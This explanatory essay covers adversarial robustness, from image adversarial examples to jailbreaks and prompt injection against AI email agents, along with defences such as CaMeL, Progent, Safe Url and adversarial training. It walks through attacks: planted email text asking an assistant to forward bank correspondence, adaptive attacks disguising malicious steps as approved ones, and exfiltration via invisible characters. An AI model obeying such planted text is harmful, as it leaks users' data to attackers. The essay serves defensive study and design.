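# Can training against manipulation make learned systems robust to attack?

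## What it means to attack a learned system

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most of the learned systems discussed here are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. A large network has billions of weights. To train a network, developers give it an example, measure how far its answer is from the right one, shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to continue text this way, and further training gets it to follow instructions.

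An engineer who wants to know what a tax program does with a negative income can find the line of code that handles it. A neural network has no such line, because nobody wrote its rules. Its weights determine an answer for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, but in practice people have to run the network to find out what that answer is. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wrote that a network's computation is hard to interpret because training discovers it automatically, and that it can have "intrinsic blind spots". An attacker looks for these blind spots. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail.

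### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues studied image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of labels. They took a picture x that the network f labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r to the pixels such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel staying in its permitted range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a realistic network, so they used an approximate search. For every network and picture they tried, they found an altered version that the network got wrong but that a person could hardly tell from the original. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled every altered image an ostrich. They called such inputs adversarial examples.

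Different networks also shared some blind spots. Images altered to fool one classifier often fooled another that had a different design or had learned from different pictures. In tests on handwritten digits, between 2% and 87% of the altered images carried over, depending on the pair of networks. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on their own network and then try it on somebody else's.

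*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that even classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the right label. Very simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth alone cannot be the cause. More than a decade of work has not removed the weakness. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to small image changes as a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved.

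### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Someone attacking a language model writes words and doesn't need to keep the changes small. The two main attacks differ in who carries them out and against whom.

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's restrictions with an input that gets the model to do something the developer trained it to refuse, such as help with building weapons. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) recount in *Not what you've signed up for* that users reported jailbreaks shortly after ChatGPT came out, typically ones that set up a fictional scenario in which the chatbot had no restrictions. If a jailbreak harms anyone, it is usually someone outside the conversation.

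In a prompt injection the user is the victim. The name dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI, was supposed to translate a passage and instead obeyed an instruction inside the passage. It did so even when the prompt warned that the passage might contain a trick. A day later the programmer Simon Willison proposed a name for the problem; Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, located the trouble in how people were building software on the model, by gluing their own instructions and somebody else's text together into one string. The model receives a single stretch of text, and nothing outside the text marks which words are orders and which are material to work on. (The database attack known as SQL injection exploits a similar confusion.)

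Greshake and colleagues then showed that an attacker doesn't need to talk to the assistant at all. In what they called indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page, document or email that someone else's assistant later reads. They showed that this worked on real products. For example, text on a web page, invisible to the person viewing it, could steer the version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in the browser's sidebar.

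In its narrower sense, "prompt injection" means text that a third party places in material a language model processes, to make the model act against its user's intent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also uses the term for attacks by the user. The narrower sense is more helpful because the two kinds of attack need different responses. A company can ban a user who keeps trying to jailbreak its model, but banning the victim of a prompt injection would not stop the attacker.

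### A stranger's email

Suppose a user lets an assistant built on a language model read and send email from her account. She asks it to go through the new mail and deal with anything routine. One message, from a stranger, looks like ordinary business correspondence but also contains a request that the assistant forward her recent exchange with her bank to an outside address. The assistant has to read the message to do its job. The attack succeeds if the assistant forwards the exchange, and fails if it summarises the message without acting on the request.

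This is a standard case. Greshake and colleagues described attacks on assistants that read mail, hold personal data and send messages, and Vassilev and colleagues include forwarding mail to an attacker's inbox in their taxonomy. They also describe a worse variant, in which the planted text gets the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so the attack spreads by itself.

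Acting on requests in emails is a large part of what the user wants from the assistant, so it should not ignore them all. If a colleague asks for the minutes of a meeting, the user wants them sent. Whether a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and what the user has authorised, which the wording may not reveal. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a test of two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, on 8,400 professional-looking emails. (A detector is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as malicious or harmless.) The emails came in pairs that differed by a single clause, so that one asserted authority and the other was neutral. None used the phrases typical of known attacks. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, the two detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59.

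The user's own instruction matters too. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, which likens these attacks to phishing emails, warns that a broad instruction to review one's email and take whatever action is needed makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. The user in the example gave almost exactly that instruction.

### Threat models and success rates

Whether the assistant is secure depends on which attackers it has to withstand. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the example, the stranger wants the bank correspondence. He can send the user as many emails as he likes, but he cannot alter her instructions or the model's weights. He may not know which model she uses, or he may have a copy to practise on. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the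 defence works, as cryptographers do about their ciphers. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is hard to test. Either it rules nothing out, or a critic can trivially refute it with an attack that the defence was not designed to stop. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, also points out that figures from different threat models are not directly comparable.

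A test of a defence can use static or adaptive attacks. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence being tested. An adaptive attack is revised by the attacker in response to how the defended system behaves. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with static attacks to be of very limited use, since those attacks were tuned to older defences and may fail against a new one for uninteresting reasons.

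Attacks developed against a particular model can succeed far more often than previously known ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, describes tests on an assistant running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the previous October. The assistant worked through office tasks in a simulated environment where some of the data, such as emails and files, contained planted instructions. The strongest previously known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but the result is still relevant to testing, because anyone who had stopped at the first figure would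 have thought the assistant fairly safe.

CAISI's staff and their British colleagues were red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf, or at least with good intentions, to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

The percentages are attack success rates, which can be counted per attempt or per task. The per-attempt rate is the share of individual attacks that reach the attacker's goal. The per-task rate is the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of tries. The two rates can differ greatly for the same system. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Repeating an attack on a language model is worthwhile because the same input can produce a different output each time. When CAISI tried attacks on five malicious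 tasks, the average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance on every task, the rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%, so presumably the attacks failed nearly every time on some tasks and succeeded almost at once on others.

Attacks also vary in how much harm they would cause. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them, and averaging over the five gives each the same weight.

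### Average performance and the worst input

Machine learning researchers usually judge a model by its average performance. They run it on examples held out from training and count the errors. A few hundred or a few thousand examples give a good estimate, and by this measure a model that is right 99% of the time is good.

That habit fails once an attacker chooses the inputs. In digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, one small network misread only 1.64% of its test images. Its error rate was 0% when they added random noise at a strength of 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, but 100% when they altered the digits deliberately, with an average distortion of only 0.058. The deliberate changes were smaller than the noise but did far more damage, because a search had found the few directions in which the network was weak, and random noise almost never points in those directions.

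Carlini and colleagues write the quantity that matters to security as a small change to the usual one. Let L be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer f(x) is when the right answer is y. Average-case performance is the expected loss over ordinary inputs:

E [ L(f(x), y) ]

For the worst case, the attacker may replace each input x with any x′ that lies within a distance ε of it, and picks the most damaging one:

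E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], over all x′ within ε of x

Sampling is enough to estimate the first expression. The second needs the true maximum for every input, which nobody can compute for most networks, so testers use the worst input they found instead. The true figure is at least as bad as their estimate. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and the failure of one attack doesn't show that others would fail.

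Ordinary testing is a poor substitute for deliberately searching for failures, as an attacker would. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. That failure rate may be acceptable for a user whose inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker who finds the bad input can use it every day. A public red-teaming competition that NIST helped to analyse showed a similar pattern. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack assistants running on 13 leading models. Most attempts failed, but at least one succeeded against each model.

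Even the second expression is too simple for language models. An image attack may change the picture by at most ε, whereas the stranger can write any email he likes. Rando and colleagues add that success is also harder to define, since someone has to judge whether free text is harmful, and the judge is often another language model with weaknesses of its own.

Any measure of robustness also has to count over-refusal, which means refusing or ignoring harmless requests because they resemble attacks. A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless, so a developer can't solve the problem by making the model as suspicious as possible. An assistant that ignored every request in every email would stop the stranger's attack, but it would also never send the colleague her minutes.

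Developers use more than one kind of protection. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and ignore injected instructions, and also uses automated monitoring, restricted environments and requests for the user's confirmation before important actions. The training is meant to change what the model does when it reads the stranger's email. Most of the other measures limit the damage if the model does the wrong thing, which is known as containment. How much can training help a model resist an attacker who adapts, and what protection has to come from outside the model however well the training goes?

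## The case for securing the system around the model

Many security specialists would not rely on training to protect the user from the stranger's email. They advise developers to assume that an attacker will sometimes control what the model writes, and to build the rest of the system so that this does little harm. The advice comes from experience with conventional software, where filters for malicious input kept missing new variants of an attack, and the lasting fixes changed the structure that the attack relied on.

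### How a database stops SQL injection

SQL is the language in which most programs query databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer's balance by pasting whatever name the customer typed into a ready-made query:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'NAME'
```

If the customer types tom, the database returns Tom's balance. In the textbook example from OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a standard guide for web developers, an attacker types `tom' or '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark after "tom" ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the query:

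```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, every row meets the condition and the database returns everybody's balance.

The remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer writes a question mark where the name should go and sends the name separately:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The database fixes the structure of the query (which table, which column, what comparison) before it handles the name. It can then only compare the name with the entries in the column. If the attacker types the same text as before, the database looks for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds no match.

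This works for every input because it doesn't depend on judging the input. The programmer has already fixed the query's structure, so no string can change it, even one no attacker has thought of yet. An older method, escaping, tries to neutralise dangerous characters before they reach the query. It depends on the programmer handling every case correctly, and OWASP strongly discourages it.

Parameterised queries have limits. The name of a table or column can't be a parameter, so a program that takes one from the user has to check it against a list of permitted names. Parameterised queries also don't stop an attacker from entering another customer's name, since that is valid input. This is one reason OWASP recommends restricting what each database account may read.

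Programmers also have to use the fix. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, issued an alert with the FBI after attackers exploited SQL injection flaws in a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. The fix had been common knowledge for two decades, but manufacturers were still shipping products with the flaw.

### No boundary inside the model

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that it is dangerous to expect a similar fix for prompt injection, even though the name suggests one might exist. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes that a database treats instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only ever predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word). The model processes the user's request and the stranger's email with the same arithmetic,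 and both affect its prediction.

Developers can mark the email as data, or train the model to prioritise the user's instructions over anything in the email. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but objects that they impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't have one. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fix SQL injection.

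The argument is about what a system can enforce. A database can finish interpreting a query before it handles the name a user entered, so the name can't change the query. Whether a model treats a sentence as an order depends on what its weights compute for that particular text, so a promise of safety would have to cover every text an attacker might write. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which current models kept no usable separation between instructions and data, and neither prompting nor further training reliably produced one. These findings don't rule out that training could make mistakes rare, and neither does David C, whose wording ("may never") is careful.

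Even with a perfect boundary, the email assistant would still have to decide which requests in the mail to act on.

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He tells designers to assume that anyone who can get text to the model has direct access to its tools, and to ask what the worst result would be. If the risk is too high even with safeguards, he suggests that the system may be a poor use for a language model.

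### The confused deputy

The phrase alludes to a well-known story in computer security. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics about its own use in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. Users could also tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output.

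The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had authority from both the operators and the user. It should have used the user's authority to write the user's output, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using. Hardy finds the obvious fixes inadequate. Blocking writes to the billing file would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and blocking writes to the whole directory would stop users who had good reason to write there. At one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

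Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler holds a capability for its statistics file, and the user hands over a capability for the place where the output should go. The user can't hand over a capability for the billing file because he doesn't have one, so nobody needs to inspect file names.

The email assistant is in the compiler's position. It has the user's authority to read her bank correspondence and send mail, but the stranger supplies the request. When the assistant forwards the correspondence, the mail server receives mail from an authorised program using the right account. The assistant's case is worse than the compiler's, though. The compiler received its two authorities by separate routes, so a programmer could rewrite it to use the right one at each step, whereas a language model receives the user's words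 and the stranger's by the same route.

### Security mindset

Capabilities and parameterised queries both protect a system without requiring the defender to outthink the attacker. Eliezer Yudkowsky recommended this way of thinking to AI developers before prompt injection existed, in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He took the term "security mindset" from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* quotes Schneier's definition: "the security mindset involves thinking about how things can be made to fail."

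Yudkowsky distinguishes this from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. In his example, an ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read a file of passwords, so he encrypts it and hides the key, and perhaps then hides a key to the key. With every layer he adds, he still assumes that the attacker won't find the last key.

Somebody with a security mindset stores only a hash of each password, a number that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the system hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the whole password file still can't use it to log in, so the defender no longer has to assume that nobody can read it.

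Yudkowsky doesn't object to extra layers of defense as a fallback. But he wants a simple, solid reason why the system is safe, with as few assumptions as possible, and he doesn't think a series of weak defenses provides one. He suggested letting an AI system use only abilities its operators have approved in advance, so that its safety doesn't depend on someone pressing a stop button in time.

Some AI researchers reject his wider use of the idea, arguing that the training process is not an opponent searching for flaws. That objection hardly applies here, because the stranger who sends the email is such an opponent. The email assistant should be designed without the assumption that the model will recognise manipulation when it reads it.

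### Taking authority away

The simplest form of containment is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. OWASP tells administrators to start from nothing and work out what access a database account needs, rather than start with full access and decide what to remove. An assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need to be able to send it. Without that ability, it can't forward the user's bank correspondence, however persuasive a stranger's email is.

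But she would also lose the assistant's help with the minutes, and once she lets it send mail, that permission is too broad to protect her. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes this point about sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. If a sandbox permits email, planted text can still make the model put sensitive data into a plausible message.

David C recommends a finer rule, which came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The assistant may open all the user's mail while it has read only her instruction. Once it reads the stranger's message, it may do only what the stranger could do, so it can no longer open her bank correspondence. The system has to identify who wrote the message, but it doesn't have to judge whether the message is honest.

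Taken literally, the rule also stops the assistant from sending the minutes, because the colleague who asked for them has no right to send mail from the user's account. The assistant can therefore do useful work only if it is split so that one part reads messages and a different part acts.

### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, collect six ways to arrange such a split. (An agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions, such as sending mail or running code.) All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can give reliable guarantees for general-purpose agents built on current models, so every pattern gives up some generality.

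| Pattern | Restriction | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it sits in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
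| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads untrusted text; the model with tools handles the results without seeing them | Falsify those results |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text comes in | Falsify values that the program passes along |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect which lookup the model requests, if it was in the prompt |

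Suppose the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry can't add a step or redirect the email, but can still corrupt the schedule the boss receives.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, leaves a similar gap. The model without tools might extract an address from a message and store it under a label. The model with tools then has an email sent to the address stored under that label, without seeing the address. An attacker who plants text in the message can't give instructions to the model with tools, but can still change which address is stored.

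CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is designed to close that gap. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the design. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted sources when the program calls it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no learned parts, runs the program. It tags every value it handles and tracks the tags as the program copies and combines values. Narisetty and colleagues explain that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy written in advance.

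Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the minutes to a colleague at the address in their latest email. The privileged model writes a program with four steps: find the email, have the quarantined model extract the address, fetch the minutes, and send them. If somebody has slipped text into the email that makes the quarantined model return a different address, the program uses that address. But the address is still tagged as coming from the body of an email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a recipient's address stays marked as untrusted after the extraction. If a policy requires trusted recipients for sensitive documents, the interpreter stops before sending and can ask the user.

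The stranger's request for her bank correspondence fails even if the email completely manipulates the quarantined model. If the program only summarises new mail, it has no step that fetches old messages from the bank, and text that arrives later can't add one. If the program does act on requests in the mail, the tags on the bank's messages can restrict them to the user and the bank, so the interpreter blocks any attempt to send them to an outside address.

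CaMeL's published results come from AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. As Narisetty and colleagues report them, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Seven percentage points is a small loss for stopping every attack within the threat model, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. However, *ToolFence* (2026) found an adapted version of CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings to the prompt.

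### Watching what leaves

OpenAI takes a looser approach in ChatGPT, which has to handle tasks that nobody can plan in advance. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) borrows a method from conventional security called source-sink analysis. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. The stranger's email is a source, and the ability to send mail to an outside address is a sink. A defender who can't block every source can still guard the sinks.

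The attacks OpenAI sees most often try to make ChatGPT send information from a conversation to a third party, for instance by opening a web address that contains it. OpenAI's guard, Safe Url, is meant to detect when the assistant is about to send out information it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the assistant to find another way to do the task. The same mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, as well as searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool.

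OpenAI compares the assistant to a human customer-service agent who can hand out refunds. Some customers will lie to the agent, and a few may threaten him. His employer trains its staff but expects them to be fooled now and then, so its computer system caps the refund any one customer can get. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls would apply to a human employee in the same job and to build those.

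The comparison is useful because companies do operate with employees whom a good liar can fool. Some fraud still gets through, but with a cap the company loses little each time. For the email assistant, a comparable control would hold back any message that carries text from the bank thread to an address the user has never written to, and show it to her first. The control would apply regardless of why the assistant tried to send the message.

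OpenAI writes that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model has been trained to refuse them, and that Safe Url is for the rest. A well-made attack can still succeed often. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email that posed as routine correspondence about staffing and worked in 50% of tests when the user had asked for thorough research into her mail. OpenAI's post gives no figure for how often Safe Url catches a leak.

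### Lost usefulness

Planning before reading suits tasks whose steps are obvious from the request. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, note that AgentDojo consists almost entirely of such tasks. For example, an assistant asked to pay a bill stored in a named file can tell in advance that it must read the file and send the money. By their count, only 6 of the 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan after seeing something new. A defence that holds the assistant to its first plan will therefore look better on AgentDojo than it would in ordinary work.

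Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all require replanning. The tasks take about seven steps on average, compared with three or four in AgentDojo. Each also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the buyer to log in first. Assistants protected by CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks. Progent, which restricts the tools an assistant may call, also lost much of its usefulness, because accurate permissions are hard to write for a large set of tools. Li and colleagues conclude that almost all of the ten defences they tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

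The user's instruction to "deal with anything routine" is a request of this kind, because nobody can plan the replies before reading the mail. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for this approach, since the assistant can't do its job unless untrusted text leads to a consequential action. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve each action. This works if she reads every request, but someone who has approved forty harmless emails may well approve the next one without reading it.

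How much an outer control protects also depends on how it fits into the surrounding system. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL as a gate on shell commands, the typed commands that operate a computer. Across five models, with 200 pairings of attack and task for each, neither this gate nor an adaptation of Progent measurably improved security. The only defence added in that round that did improve it worked on the model itself. The study limits the finding to its own adaptations, and a gate on commands leaves out much of the full CaMeL. Still, a developer who applies CaMeL's principle without rebuilding the whole assistant can't expect the same results.

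### Harm within permitted actions

A policy can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that is replying to an attacker's email at the user's request. The policy permits both the reply and the recipient, but hidden text in the attacker's message might still get the assistant to look up other information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. Even a user who checks the draft carefully could miss it.

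An email that stays inside the company can also do damage. The same authors mention a message in the user's name that asks a co-worker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. A rule against sending data outside would not stop it. CaMeL can block the message if the tags show that its text came from an outsider and the policy forbids sending such text, but that policy would also block the forwarding of an outsider's ordinary message.

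Narisetty and colleagues describe further leaks that remain even if the policy is right. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels against its own system. In a side channel, secret information escapes through a program's behaviour instead of through the data it sends. If a program stops with an error only when a secret has a certain value, anyone who can see whether it stopped learns something about the secret. The tags don't prevent this because the program hasn't sent a tagged value anywhere.

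A developer can prove things about a deterministic gate, but such a proof also assumes that the tags are correct. These systems generally treat whatever the user types as trusted, even though she may paste in text from a web page without knowing what it contains. FIDES, a related system, treats a value as trusted if somebody forgot to tag it.

### An attacker who knows about the gate

Most of the impressive figures for these systems come from tests with static attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that defences inside the model also looked strong until researchers attacked twelve of them adaptively, and most failed more than 90% of the time. They therefore tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments, with adaptive attacks.

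The check itself is ordinary software, but a language model writes the list and can extend it during a task based on what the tools return. That model is the obvious target. Narisetty and colleagues wrote planted text that presented the malicious action as a harmless, already approved step, in the hope that the policy-writing model would add it to the list. They tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo and repeated the experiment three times. They measured attack success as the share of pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal in which the attacker achieved that goal.

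| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth of its undefended rate, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. The model ignored the planted text in the office tasks even without a defence, so those tasks can't show whether Progent helps. Excluding them gives similar results, with mean attack success of 38.7% without a defence, 6.4% with Progent under the standard attack, and 4.0% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

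The adaptive attack may have been a poor one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording they used on the policy-writing model also made the assistant less likely to obey. They tried only one kind of attack on one weak model, and didn't test attacks that use only permitted tools or attacks optimised with access to the model's weights. The work has not been peer-reviewed, and they work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this principle. Progent's creators report similar results from their own adaptive tests, with attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% on a stronger model. This is still thin evidence for a claim about every attacker who knows the defence.

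The last row of the table shows that the assistant finished 45% of its tasks without Progent and about 26% with it under adaptive attack. Some of the drop in attack success may therefore come from the assistant doing less overall, whether the user or an attacker asked for it. Progent also needed around fifteen times as many calls to a language model per task.

### When the text itself is the harm

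Containment helps least against jailbreaks. The attacker is the user, and the model already has only the user's privileges, so the rule about dropping privileges changes nothing. If the user persuades the model to explain how to build a weapon, the explanation itself is the harm. An interpreter that checks tool calls can't stop it because the model hasn't made any.

A narrow product can avoid much of this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture shop's chatbot that compares each question with a list of requests its developers expected and rejects any that differ too much. The chatbot never needs to discuss weapons. A general assistant can't work from such a list, because people ask it questions its developers didn't expect. The developers can use a detector to screen its answers, but the detector is usually another learned system that an attacker can try to fool.

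The same gap exists for some prompt injections. CaMeL explicitly excludes attacks whose only effect is on what the assistant tells the user. Suppose the stranger's email gets the assistant to report, in an otherwise accurate summary, that the user's bank wants her to call a certain number today. The assistant has used no tool it shouldn't have, and every value has the right tag. She may make the call unless the model itself discounts what the stranger wrote.

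## The case for training, and how adversarial training works

No control outside the model would stop the false message about the bank. Developers who train models against manipulation want the model itself to notice that something is odd.

If an assistant obeys strangers, it does so because of what it learned, and developers can change that by changing its training. External safeguards leave the fault in the model, so it still matters wherever nobody has built a safeguard. Jailbreaks are the clearest example, since they don't require the model to have tools.

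Training could also make an assistant more useful. Assistants that had to plan before reading failed many tasks that required replanning. Asking the user about every email leaves her with much of the work she wanted to hand over. To send the colleague the minutes and refuse the stranger on its own, an assistant has to read untrusted text and judge which request she would want it to act on.

### Pope's objection to the security analogy

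Quintin Pope, who works on alignment (the effort to give AI systems the values their developers intend), doubts that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to machine learning. His *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) criticizes, among other things, Yudkowsky's use of the security mindset.

Pope thinks machine learning is unlike other fields and that many of its results surprise experts and outsiders alike. Rearranging a security protocol easily breaks it. For example, a website can add a salt, a piece of random text, to each password before hashing it, but a salt added after hashing is nearly useless. Pope argues that neural networks tolerate much bigger changes, so a rule of thumb that works for security protocols may be wrong for them.

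Pope also argues that a security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn what gets through and use that. But a training method that gives an AI system good values 99% of the time should keep working about as well, because the training process doesn't adapt to defeat it. He considers such a method very close to a full solution.

Deployed models do face intelligent attackers, however, and Pope accepts this. He writes that some users will search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and that ChatGPT behaved as intended in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever prompter. His 99% argument is about giving a model good values in the first place. The stranger who emails the assistant is one of the attackers who adapt, and Pope himself expects a 99% defence to stop working soon against them.

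Pope doesn't think good values require perfect robustness, though. Any person, however moral, would behave badly under enough pain or exhaustion, and people sensibly try to stay out of such situations. He expects that developers can more easily train an AI system to avoid situations where an attack would succeed than make it immune to every attack. An email assistant trained this way might check with the user before forwarding anything from her bank, but it would still have to recognize when to check.

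Pope gives a good reason not to dismiss training merely because filters failed in conventional software, but he doesn't show that training holds up against an attacker who picks the worst possible input. Researchers who study image classifiers have worked on that problem the longest, and they include attacks in the training process.

### Training against the worst input

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs made to fool it, with the correct behaviour as the target. The obvious worry is that the model will learn to resist only the attacks it has seen, as a filter does. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tried to avoid this by first defining a whole class of attacks and then training against the worst member of the class. Their goal is to choose the network's weights, θ, so as to achieve

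min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and L is again the loss on a picture x with the correct label y. The attacker can change the picture by adding any δ from an allowed set S. For small colour photographs, S usually contains every change that moves each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice. The part that starts with E is the same average worst-case loss that Carlini and colleagues use to measure robustness, and the developer looks for the weights that minimise it.

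Training alternates between an attack and a correction. The attack, or inner search, uses projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts with a random change from S. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value in the picture would increase the loss, moves each value a small step in that direction, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2, with a limit of 8.

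The correction, or outer update, treats the altered picture as an ordinary training example with its original label. It shifts every weight slightly to reduce the loss on that picture. The next round of training searches for new changes that fool the updated network.

The correction is calculated with δ held fixed, although the worst δ changes once the weights move. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, shows that for smooth functions a correction calculated at the worst input still reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not quite smooth enough for the theorem, and PGD finds only an approximately worst input, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily.

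Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD was missing much worse inputs. For each of several pictures, they started the search from 100,000 random points. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but the loss was nearly the same each time. They conjectured that no attack using the same kind of calculation would do much better. They had no proof, and every search could have missed a rare, far worse input.

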